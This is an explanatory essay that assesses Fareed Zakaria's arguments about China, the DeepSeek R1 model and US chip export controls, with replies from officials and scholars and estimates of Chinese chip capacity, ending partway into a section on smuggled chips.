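# Fareed Zakaria on AI, US-China Rivalry and Chip Export Controls

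## Who is Fareed Zakaria, and what did he mean by a "new China scare"?

Fareed Zakaria is an Indian-born American journalist and author who covers foreign policy. Since 2008 he has presented "Fareed Zakaria GPS", a weekly CNN interview programme that he opens with a commentary called "My Take". UC San Diego's *Fareed Zakaria of CNN to Speak on U.S.-China Relations* (2024) reports that he was also writing a long-running column for The Washington Post and a daily newsletter, and had published five bestselling books. He holds a doctorate in political science from Harvard, and in the 1990s he was managing editor of Foreign Affairs, where he later published two long essays on China and American power. Since 2019 he has argued that American officials and commentators exaggerate the threat from China. Since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American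 ones, he has also argued that American limits on selling chips to China may harm the United States more than they help it.

Those limits concern AI chips, the processors that do the calculations behind systems such as ChatGPT. A company trains a model by running text through it and repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the output improves. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands, and developers link tens of thousands of chips so that they work as a single machine. The speed at which each chip calculates and the speed at which it passes results to its neighbours therefore both matter. The company needs the chips again after training, since every answer to a user takes fresh calculation. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, and a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes them with machines that only a few American,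 Dutch and Japanese companies can build. People in the field call the total calculating capacity "compute".

The US government restricts China's compute through export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods to particular countries or buyers. Donald Trump's first administration aimed such rules at individual firms, notably the telecoms company Huawei, and Joe Biden's greatly widened them, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the most powerful AI chips and for the equipment China would need to make advanced chips itself. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) liken the move to dropping "an economic bomb". Under some conditions, the rules also barred foreign companies from selling China chips made with American equipment, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Officials cited Chinese weapons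 and surveillance, but Gregory Allen, an analyst at another Washington think tank, told the journalist Alex W. Palmer that the real target was China's AI industry and that semiconductors were "the means to that end". Nvidia responded by altering chips for Chinese customers so that they exchanged data more slowly, which brought them under the limit without reducing their arithmetic speed. In October 2023 the department closed that gap by setting the limit on processing power alone, and it extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries through which chips might travel to China. The rules have changed since, most recently in November 2026, according to *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026).

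### The argument of the 2020 essay

Zakaria first set out his view of China at length in *The New China Scare* (Zakaria, 2020), which begins in February 1947, with President Harry Truman looking for support to help the Greek government fight a communist insurgency. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, offered his backing if Truman would make a speech and "scare the hell out of the country". Truman did, and Dean Acheson, one of the advisers in the room, admitted in his memoirs that the administration had made its argument "clearer than truth". Zakaria thought that both parties, the military establishment and much of the press were now exaggerating the threat from China in the same way. The piece appeared in the January/February 2020 issue of Foreign Affairs, but Zakaria dates it on his website to 6 December 2019, almost three years before the chip controls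 of October 2022.

Zakaria argues that the threat from China is exaggerated. He accepts that China is a repressive state, that Xi Jinping has reversed what little political reform there was, and that China has become a competitor and "in some places a rival", but he doubts that these facts make it a vital threat. He blames the Soviet scare for McCarthyism, a nuclear arms race and the Vietnam War, and he expected a cold war with China to last longer and cost more.

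Zakaria identifies three assumptions behind the new mood: that engagement with China failed, that Chinese foreign policy is now the chief danger to American interests and to the international order, and that active confrontation would work better than the old approach. He illustrates the first by quoting Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former officials who wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2018 that engagement did not transform China's "internal development and external behavior".

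Zakaria answers that engagement was only ever part of American policy. From the late 1970s, American governments drew China into the world economy while they sold arms to Taiwan and supported other Asian powers. When the Pentagon cut its forces around the world after the Cold War, it kept at least 100,000 troops in Asia. George W. Bush accepted India as a nuclear power, largely to add another check on China, and Barack Obama made new military agreements with Australia and Japan. Zakaria calls this policy "engagement plus deterrence" and judges it by how China behaves abroad. Mao Zedong once told an audience in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of mankind and leave the other half socialist, and by one estimate Mao's China and its successors trained 20,000 fighters in Africa between 1964 and 1985. By 2019 China was the second-largest funder of the United Nations, had more peacekeepers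 in the field than the other four permanent members of the Security Council combined, and had supported 182 of 190 sanctions resolutions since 2000. It had not gone to war since 1979 or, he added, used lethal military force abroad since 1988. That last point was out of date by June 2020, when Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly border clash, as Zakaria acknowledged in his next essay for the journal.

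Zakaria first addresses the economic side of the supposed threat. He accepts that China forces foreign companies to hand over technology, subsidises its favoured firms and obstructs outsiders, and he gives the Trump administration some credit for tackling this. But he disputes how much harm these practices do. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, had said that nobody could seriously argue that unfair Chinese practices reduced American growth by even a tenth of a percentage point a year. A Credit Suisse tally of nontariff barriers to foreign goods from 1990 to 2013 put the United States first, with almost 450, and China fifth, with a third as many.

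Writers had made nearly all of these charges against Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, in books such as *The Coming War With Japan* and Clyde Prestowitz's *Trading Places*. The fear faded when Japan's growth slowed. The parallel works well as a warning about trade panics but is weaker as a guide to China, for reasons Zakaria himself gives. Japan grew rich as an ally of the United States, almost a protectorate, whereas China has always been outside the American alliances. And while Japan slowed down, Zakaria expected China's economy to be the largest in the world by every measure within ten to fifteen years.

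Zakaria argues that a country of that weight will want more influence, much as the young United States did when it declared the Western Hemisphere closed to European powers in 1823. He thinks American governments should decide how much Chinese influence they can tolerate, so that their objections are taken seriously when China goes too far. He contrasts China with Russia, which he regards as a spoiler that benefits from disorder. He wrote that Chinese hackers steal military and commercial secrets but do not try to discredit American or European elections.

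Zakaria concedes nearly all of the criticism of China's repression. He writes that the country has gone backwards politically, a verdict he calls "unambiguous". He calls the treatment of the Uighurs in Xinjiang a human rights crisis, and he writes that the state has begun to use facial recognition and artificial intelligence to build an "Orwellian system of social control". He considers this a tragedy for the Chinese people and an obstacle to Chinese leadership in the world, but he does not accept it as proof that American policy failed. The essay mentions AI only here, and he treats it purely as a tool of domestic control. Three years later, American officials cited Chinese surveillance and military modernisation as reasons for the chip controls.

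Zakaria suspects that advocates of confrontation hope China will collapse as the Soviet Union did. He thinks the comparison is wrong because China has a strong sense of unity, and its size and economic weight would survive a change of regime. China is also tied to the United States in a way the Soviet Union never was. American exports to China had risen by 527 percent since 2001, and hundreds of thousands of Chinese students were at American universities. He warned that the United States would lose its privileged place in technology if it shut out that talent. He also asks how China's leaders would react to containment, which would prove right the hardliners in Beijing who had said for years that the Americans meant to keep China down.

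### Huawei and the split in technology

Zakaria thought the first Trump administration was pursuing two contradictory policies. It wanted China to buy more American goods and admit more American investment, which would bind the economies together and, in his view, increase American leverage. But it also wanted to sever technology ties with China and make other countries do the same. Deliberately cutting trade, investment and technology links is known as decoupling.

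His test case was Huawei, whose equipment many countries were choosing for their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. American officials feared that the Chinese state could use it for spying. Zakaria reported that they had asked 61 countries to ban the company and that three had agreed, all of them close allies. He mentioned that the United States had no rival 5G technology to offer, but he put more weight on trade, since China was the largest trading partner of many of these countries. One head of government told him, "Please do not ask us to choose between the United States and China." Zakaria expected many such countries to stay out of the quarrel or play one power off against the other, rather than side with China.

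Zakaria's point most relevant to the later dispute over chips was that an isolated China with its own supply chains and technology would be "impervious to U.S. pressure". A supplier can threaten to withhold what a customer cannot make. Once it carries out the threat, the customer has a strong reason to learn to make the product, and if it succeeds, the threat no longer works. The argument depends heavily on how long China would need, which Zakaria did not estimate. Whether Chinese firms can now make the chips they need is still in dispute.

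His account of the Huawei campaign was fair when he wrote it. Meyer (2019), in *The U.S. Is Losing Its Crusade Against Huawei*, reported that Britain had decided to allow the company's equipment outside the core of its network, while Germany and Poland had declined to block it. But in July 2020, seven months after Zakaria's essay, Prime Minister Boris Johnson banned Huawei from Britain's 5G network, as NDTV reported. Two years of diplomacy had failed to secure such a ban. It came after the US restricted Huawei's supply of chips made with US technology, because British security advisers could no longer vouch for the parts the company would use instead.

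Other governments followed. According to the World Trade Institute (2023), all the members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have banned Huawei from their 5G networks. Tech Monitor counts eleven European Union members with restrictions on suppliers such as Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE. That makes at least fifteen countries besides the United States, five times the number Zakaria gave.

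Many of these restrictions fall well short of a ban. Romania and Sweden are among the few EU countries that have explicitly banned Chinese 5G vendors, according to Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2024). Germany told its operators to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026, but let them keep Chinese antennas. Italy decides case by case, and in 2020 it stopped the operator Fastweb from signing a 5G deal with Huawei (Euronews, 2024). In January 2026 the European Commission proposed that operators across the EU phase out risky suppliers within 36 months, but member states asked for a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In early December 2026 the same governments dropped a plan that would have let the EU name whole countries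 as cyber security risks, reportedly because they feared economic retaliation from China. They kept the power to ban individual companies, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). The campaign has achieved much less outside the rich world, and Huawei still builds 5G networks in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia, according to Inside Towers' *Huawei Shows Growth Despite U.S. Ban*.

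So Zakaria was largely right, except about the allies. He had called the campaign's poor results "an early indicator" of how a broader decoupling would go, but they are a misleading guide to controls on AI chips. To keep Huawei out of foreign networks, American officials had to persuade dozens of governments to refuse a good product for which the United States had no substitute. The best AI chips, by contrast, are American, and the export rules bind many foreign manufacturers whether or not their governments approve.

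### Replies from the officials and scholars

The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the essay as one of a few exceptions to the prevailing alarm. The people Zakaria was arguing against had mostly made their case already, or made it later in other disputes.

Campbell and Ratner's article drew enough disagreement that Foreign Affairs printed a debate about it in the summer of 2018, *Did America Get China Wrong?* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2018), to which both men contributed. In a 2019 essay that The Hill quotes, Campbell and Jake Sullivan, later Biden's national security adviser, warned against "assuming that competition can succeed in transforming China where engagement failed" and called for "clear-eyed coexistence". So by the time Zakaria's essay came out, quoting Campbell for the view that engagement had failed, Campbell had already rejected the hope that confrontation would remake China.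 The Washington consensus was looser than Zakaria made it out to be. Coexistence did not rule out chip controls, however. Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and Campbell also served in Biden's administration.

Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist, made the fullest scholarly case that engagement failed in his 2022 book *Getting China Wrong*. He calls the policy "a gamble rather than a blunder" with very long odds, according to Hudson Institute's review of the book, *Fooling Ourselves in the Far East*. On this account, the policy was meant to encourage markets in China that would create pressure for democracy; George W. Bush said in 2001 that trade with China was "good policy for democracy". This points to a weakness in Zakaria's essay. He writes that few American officials ever claimed engagement would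 lead inexorably to liberal democracy, but also that they hoped for it, "even expected it". Campbell and Ratner had described just such a failed expectation. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a sceptical review of Friedberg, defends the policy by saying it "just hasn't succeeded yet", a claim no evidence could refute. Zakaria's defence is better because he asks how engagement affected China's conduct abroad, which can be checked.

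Matt Pottinger, Trump's senior adviser on China, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attacked Zakaria on that ground. In the spring of 2024 they argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should try to win its competition with China rather than manage it. Zakaria, in *The dangerous new call for regime change in Beijing*, accused them of reviving Cold War containment as tensions were easing. They answered within days in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), writing that Zakaria had counted the risks of confronting China but left out the dangers of failing to. They said China was selling Russia crucial supplies for its war in Ukraine and moving to seize territory from the Philippines in the South China Sea. They added that the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had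 cited evidence of Chinese attempts "to influence and arguably interfere" in American elections.

These are strong points against the 2020 essay, which had relied on China's restraint abroad and its supposed lack of interest in other countries' elections. Pottinger and Gallagher are less convincing about allies. They recall that West Germany bought Soviet gas over Ronald Reagan's objections and that the Europeans eventually fell into line. But Europe's economies depend on China far more than they ever did on the Soviet Union, and the two men grant that trade with China is much larger. They also complained that Zakaria had caricatured them as advocates of regime change, which they had expressly disavowed. Zakaria had some excuse, because Pottinger had told him on GPS that an effective strategy "might naturally lead to some form of regime collapse".

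### The view restated

Zakaria returned to the subject in *The Self-Doubting Superpower*, which Foreign Affairs published in December 2023 for its January/February 2024 issue. This time he criticized American pessimism in general. He borrows an idea from the economic historian Angus Maddison, that the leading power is often the one furthest ahead in the most important technologies of its day. By that test, he thinks the United States may be stronger than it was in the twentieth century. In 1989 four of the world's ten most valuable companies were American; by 2023 nine were. The country also seemed "poised to succeed" in artificial intelligence, where its startups had attracted $26 billion of venture capital that year, about six times as much as China's. But venture capital reflects investors' expectations more than the quality of the models, and Chinese models soon turned out to be better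 than the funding gap suggested.

Zakaria writes that China is a superpower but "not a spoiler state like Russia", because it grew rich inside the existing order and has much to lose from overturning it. His advice restates the old policy of accommodating China's legitimate efforts to gain influence and deterring the illegitimate ones. In the essay, published two months after the second round of chip controls, he also makes a concession relevant to his later commentaries, calling it "reasonable" to restrict China's access to America's "highest-tech exports". He objects to everything added to these restrictions, such as tariffs on allies' lumber, steel and washing machines.

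On 7 August 2024 he made the argument at a conference on China at the University of California, San Diego, with Campbell, by then deputy secretary of state, in the audience. UC San Diego's *Fareed Zakaria says ‘cold war’ is the wrong term to use* gives his reasons. China accounts for about a fifth of the world economy, compared with 7 percent for the Soviet Union at its peak, and is the largest trading partner of most countries. Saudi officials had told him they were delighted with the Biden administration but their biggest oil customer was China. The Chinese leadership also wants to restore its own country and is not trying to export revolution. He feared that Americans would "stumble into" a cold war because domestic politics left them no alternative.

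That May, Pottinger and Gallagher had cited a CIA estimate that put the Soviet economy of the mid-1970s at 57 percent of the American one, close to China's 65 percent today. The United States produced roughly a quarter of the world's output at the time, so the Soviet share would have been about 14 percent, double Zakaria's figure. But they also admitted that Americans had often overestimated Soviet growth, and correcting for that would bring the share closer to his. They suspect that Chinese growth is overestimated too, in which case the Soviet and Chinese economies would again be closer in size relative to the American one.

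Zakaria's proposal in the lecture is harder to defend. He suggested that the United States treat China as it had treated Germany and Japan after 1945, letting it prosper as long as it did not compete with America's standing as a superpower. But in 2019 he had explained why China differed from those countries, which rose under American protection, and in 2023 he had written that China was already a superpower.

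## What did Zakaria conclude from DeepSeek?

On 20 January 2025, five months after the San Diego lecture, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify it. DeepSeek was less than two years old, and few Westerners outside the AI industry had heard of it, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. On 27 January Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record for an American company, according to Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025).

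Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the model. The researchers started from V3, a general language model the company released the month before, and gave it tens of thousands of problems, many of them in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training made the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The researchers did not show the first version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The finished R1, which they also trained to write more readably, scored 79.8 percent, compared with the 79.2 percent OpenAI had reported for its reasoning model, o1. R1 was somewhat behind o1 on graduate-level science questions and well behind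 on a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 30 percent to o1's 47.

### Bigger than Sputnik?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had quickly compared R1 with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Zakaria made the same comparison in his Washington Post column of 31 January, *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, and delivered a spoken version on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025) two days later.

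Zakaria thought DeepSeek was in some ways a bigger event than Sputnik. Sputnik was part of a contest between two government space programmes, and few people took it as a sign that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. DeepSeek was a private company that had succeeded at low cost in what he called "the most important technology for the future". Americans had assumed that their lead in money, chips and innovation would keep them well ahead, and he wrote that this assumption "now looks like hubris".

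Others rejected the comparison. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that the release caused alarm but denies that it was a turning point. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. They have a point, because Sputnik was the first satellite in orbit, whereas R1 roughly equalled an existing OpenAI model. Zakaria's argument about the wider economy is stronger. A country that can produce such a company has many skilled engineers and private money to pay them, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent.

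Zakaria admitted doubts about what DeepSeek's model had really cost, how far the company had relied on American models to train it, and whether the Chinese government had secretly helped.

The cost of training is now fairly clear. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put it at $5.576 million for V3, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the final training, not its earlier research or its experiments with designs and data. Because it priced the chips as if it had rented them, the figure also doesn't show what it paid for its cluster of 2,048. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000, a figure the company first published in September 2025. The hours reported for V3 are credible, since the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) imply that a model of its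 size should need about 2.5 million.

So Zakaria's phrase "on the cheap" was fair for the training runs, though comparisons with American budgets need care. According to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That sum may include the kind of research that DeepSeek left out. R1's $294,000 also covers only the step that turned the base model into R1, and the base model itself cost nearly twenty times as much.

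Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3's base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. But they concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders cannot easily check this because DeepSeek published its models but not their training text.

The evidence that the state helped DeepSeek is weak. Three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models around the same time as R1, and CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* considers it likely that the government orchestrated the releases. Even if it did, that would not show that it paid for or built any of the models. DeepSeek's known backer is private. Kevin Xu, a commentator on Chinese technology, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* that a quantitative investment fund next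 door could "basically fund whatever they need".

Zakaria drew "two lessons and two questions" from the DeepSeek episode. The lessons are about how AI progresses, and the questions, about American policy, are whether the United States can stop China's advance and at what cost.

### Open and closed models

Zakaria's first lesson from DeepSeek is that open systems will probably outperform closed ones over time. He compares an open system to a box of Lego blocks with the instructions, and a closed one to a finished Lego structure whose maker keeps the instructions secret. Anyone with the blocks and the instructions can rebuild the model, find its weak points and improve it. He therefore expects many outside developers together to make faster progress than one company alone, as he thinks has often happened in the history of technology.

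The comparison makes open-weight models sound slightly more open than they are. A developer who downloads R1 gets the finished structure, permission to alter it, and a detailed paper on how DeepSeek built it, but not the training text, which corresponds to many of the blocks. The parameters are also hard to interpret, since they are billions of unlabeled numbers.

As evidence, Zakaria said on the programme that "many have pointed out" that DeepSeek used Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, to train. He added that it had also used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is wrong about R1, the model that caused the stir. Guo and colleagues built R1 on DeepSeek's own V3, which the company had trained from scratch on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then took two versions of Llama and four of Qwen, all much smaller than R1, and trained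 them further on about 800,000 examples that they had assembled while making R1, a process called distillation. This made the smaller models much better at reasoning, so skill passed mainly from DeepSeek's model to Meta's and Alibaba's.

The V3 report contains better support for the lesson. DeepSeek's engineers trained the model to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, an idea they credit to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, and many of their other methods also start from published work. DeepSeek then published its own improvements. But closed companies can also adopt what works from DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own discoveries secret, which is one reason to doubt that open models must eventually win.

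Open-weight models have not yet caught up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Other results from the same firm suggest that earlier estimates overrated Chinese open-weight models, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026).

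Zakaria gave no date for his forecast, so the fact that closed models have stayed ahead for nearly two years does not refute it. He was right that the open competition would come from China. In 2025 he noted that its big technology companies were releasing mostly open models and that these were "getting better and better". Open models have also gained ground in use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that its Chinese successors GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the same programming tasks as the closed models. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

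Much of this is due to price. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind the best American ones but found them drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A four-month lag hardly matters to a customer whose task an older model can already do. So open models could take much of the market without ever being the best, which is a more plausible version of Zakaria's lesson than the one he stated.

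### Invention under constraint

Zakaria's second lesson is that constraints can be useful, an idea he credits partly to Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. Art sometimes flourishes under repression because artists must find ways around the rules, and Zakaria thinks engineers are similar: "Forced to use second tier chips, Chinese engineers produced creative workarounds."

The chips were H800s, one of the versions Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips. Washington barred their sale there in 2023, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. "Second tier" fairly describes only the links. DeepSeek also used A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

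One of the workarounds dealt with the slow links. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and the model selects eight that suit each token. This avoids most of the arithmetic, but the experts are spread over many machines, so the chips must constantly send each other data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. The engineers rearranged the work so that each chip calculates on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. They also limited each token to at most four machines. The token crosses the slow connection to each machine once, then reaches the right experts inside over a connection about three times as fast. As a result, the chips spent hardly any time waiting.

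DeepSeek also saved computation by using shorter numbers. Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so if engineers scale it to fit one unusually large value, many small values round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that a large value affected only its own group, and kept the most sensitive steps in longer formats. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

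The export controls seem to explain only part of this. The effort to hide communication delays looks like a direct response to them. But shorter numbers would appeal to any company that pays for chips, and researchers were already building models out of experts in 2017, before there were any controls on AI chips. DeepSeek was also free of the commercial pressure that most young companies face. On ChinaTalk, Xu attributed its success to ample money, little office politics and no need for a commercial strategy. Zakaria partly makes this point when he quotes its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his engineers care more about research than about making money. This is an argument for patient funding and has little to do with scarcity.

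Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave the best reply on the same programme. He agreed that constraints create opportunities for innovation and thought Silicon Valley should learn from DeepSeek's methods. But he asked whether anyone would want to run a race with weights tied round their ankles: "It makes you stronger in some cases, but not always great on the race." Hoffman has an interest in the matter, as an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board, but his point is sound. Zakaria's own first lesson strengthens it. Because DeepSeek published its methods, an American company with faster chips, and more of them, can use the same methods to get more out of each chip.

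Zakaria's other example was Huawei, which released a phone with a seven-nanometre chip in 2023. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower figure generally means that more components fit on the chip. Zakaria said the export controls "explicitly banned" this kind of chip, but more precisely, the United States had restricted Huawei's supply of advanced chips and China's access to the machines that make them. The phone showed that Chinese industry could get past those barriers at least once. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a phone needs one modest processor, while a large model needs thousands of powerful ones working together.

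Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reached a conclusion close to Zakaria's in CSET's *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk?*, writing that American policymakers may be able to restrict China's hardware but "cannot control the inventiveness of Chinese AI developers". Their narrower claim, that inventiveness survives the controls, is the most defensible form of the second lesson. Zakaria goes further when he says there is "some evidence" that American bans shook China's chip makers out of "years of sclerosis". Dan Wang, a Stanford research fellow who wrote *Breakneck*, a book on China's drive to build, told him on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* in October 2025 that self-sufficiency "has always been very present in the Chinese system" and that Xi Jinping had intensified it. If so, Beijing would have wanted its own chips anyway, and the controls mainly made getting them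 urgent.

### American hubris and the China scare

In "The New China Scare" Zakaria had told Americans that they feared China too much, and after DeepSeek he told them that they had underestimated it. The two views are compatible, because a person can think China very capable without believing that it intends to do great harm. The earlier essay was about China's conduct and the costs of confronting it, and it assumed throughout that China was capable and would become more so. It even warned that an isolated China would build its own technology.

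His column fits less well with "The Self-Doubting Superpower", published only thirteen months earlier, which cited the American lead in venture capital for AI startups as a reason to expect success. In the column, he treated confidence in America's "massive lead in funding" as hubris, without acknowledging that he had shared it. The Sputnik comparison was also an odd choice for a writer who blamed the Soviet scare for an arms race and a war. He wanted his readers to be humbler about what export controls could achieve, but reminding them of Sputnik is at least as likely to make them demand more controls.

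Reid Hoffman also thought DeepSeek was a bigger event than Sputnik, and he concluded that the United States must stay ahead, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*. When Zakaria asked him whether AI might turn out like the internet, which everyone uses regardless of who leads, Hoffman answered that the values and standards built into it should be American. The two men disagree about how much it matters to be first. Zakaria put his side as a question in February. In October 2025, discussing the race among American AI companies with the journalist Karen Hao, he said it was "not clear what difference it makes to win".

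Supporters of the chip controls would object that ability is harder to separate from threat in AI than in most industries, because an army can use the same models. A Chinese government with modest aims may also adopt larger ones once it has the means. Zakaria's judgement that China is no mortal danger therefore depends heavily on his view of its leaders, which had become more pessimistic by the autumn of 2025. He told Wang that Xi seemed to be turning from economic growth towards party control, nationalism and influence abroad, and that "it feels like Xi is preparing China for a struggle with the U.S." He asked whether Xi might even be eager for confrontation.

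Wang's answer was closer to Zakaria's older view. He called Xi a cautious, patient leader who tests what he can get away with over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. He thought Xi was unlikely to try anything "really bold" soon, but that the confrontation between the two countries was real and any trade truce would be short. Zakaria told him he was "absolutely right", because leaders on both sides find it hard to persuade their own people to accept a deal in which nobody loses. In San Diego, Zakaria had made that complaint only about the Americans.

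## Can chip export controls hold China back?

Zakaria's first policy question was whether the United States could stop China "from advancing along the technology frontier". In his February 2025 CNN commentary, he answered that it could at best delay China a little, probably by "a year, maybe just several months". He argued that sanctions on Russia had shown the world economy to be "very large and porous", so "stuff gets through" however many rounds governments impose. He considered China a much harder target than Russia because it has millions of software developers and hundreds of good technology companies, and he thought "human talent on that scale will find ways to innovate".

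Zakaria also reported the opposing argument. Some people thought DeepSeek showed that the controls worked, because it had relied on Nvidia chips that were once among the best and that China would soon be unable to replace. The dates lend this some support, since Chinese companies could legally buy H800s, the chips DeepSeek used, until October 2023. R1 therefore showed what a laboratory could do with chips allowed under the first, looser version of the rules. Zakaria replied that chips would keep reaching China despite the controls and that Chinese engineers would make up for any shortage.

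### How far behind are Chinese chips?

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that China's engineers can make up for the export controls. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an autumn 2025 interview, he compares the two countries by total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. This measure favors China because it assumes that Huawei can link any number of weaker chips without losing performance.

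Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had slightly worse specifications than Nvidia's three-year-old H100, and Nvidia's newest chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implied 300,000 in 2025. Nvidia's figure for 2025 was 5 million. If each company had made only its best chip, Nvidia would have produced roughly 70 to 100 times as much computing power as Huawei that year. McGuire assumes a gap of only ten times in his calculations, because some analysts credit Huawei with far more chips, but he thinks a gap of 50 to 100 times is possible.

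He expected the gap to widen. Huawei's published plans contained no chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027, and Nvidia's best chip that year was due to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match Nvidia's total in 2027, Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips. Even on generous assumptions about how many would work, that would take 11 million silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers print chips. TSMC makes about 17 million a year for all its customers.

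China's main obstacle is that the most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. McGuire accepts that China has learned to make almost everything else itself, but he calls these machines "the single hardest thing on earth" for it to reproduce. Huawei's history supports him. In 2019 it designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC manufactured it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, the company made no more AI chips until 2024, when it made one that was substantially worse. Huawei still had talented engineers, so this is the best single piece of evidence against Zakaria's view that talent will find a way.

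In *Chip War* (2022), Tufts University historian Chris Miller describes how Soviet leaders ordered their industry to copy American chips. The country had excellent physicists and plenty of stolen chips, but its engineers couldn't learn from these how to make millions more. By the time Soviet factories had mastered one design, American companies had moved on to the next. Miller concludes that chips come from a network of specialised suppliers, which a country can't steal or quickly replace. China is far better placed than the Soviet Union was, since it has a huge consumer electronics industry and decades of experience in supplying the world, but it is also trying to catch up with companies that keep advancing.

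DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and that money had never been an issue.

McGuire served in the administration that wrote the controls, and his projections rest on company plans and disputed estimates of output. More importantly, his figures cover the chips Huawei makes but leave out much of what Chinese companies use, including American chips they bought before the bans or under later exemptions, smuggled in, or rented abroad.

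### Smuggled and rented chips

The comparison with Russia may be stronger than it first seems. Russian arms makers can use many ordinary chips that distributors sell all over the world, whereas a company training a large model needs thousands of expensive ones, nearly all from one designer, and a building with enough electricity to run them. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, suggests that such an operation is easier to hide than its size would imply.

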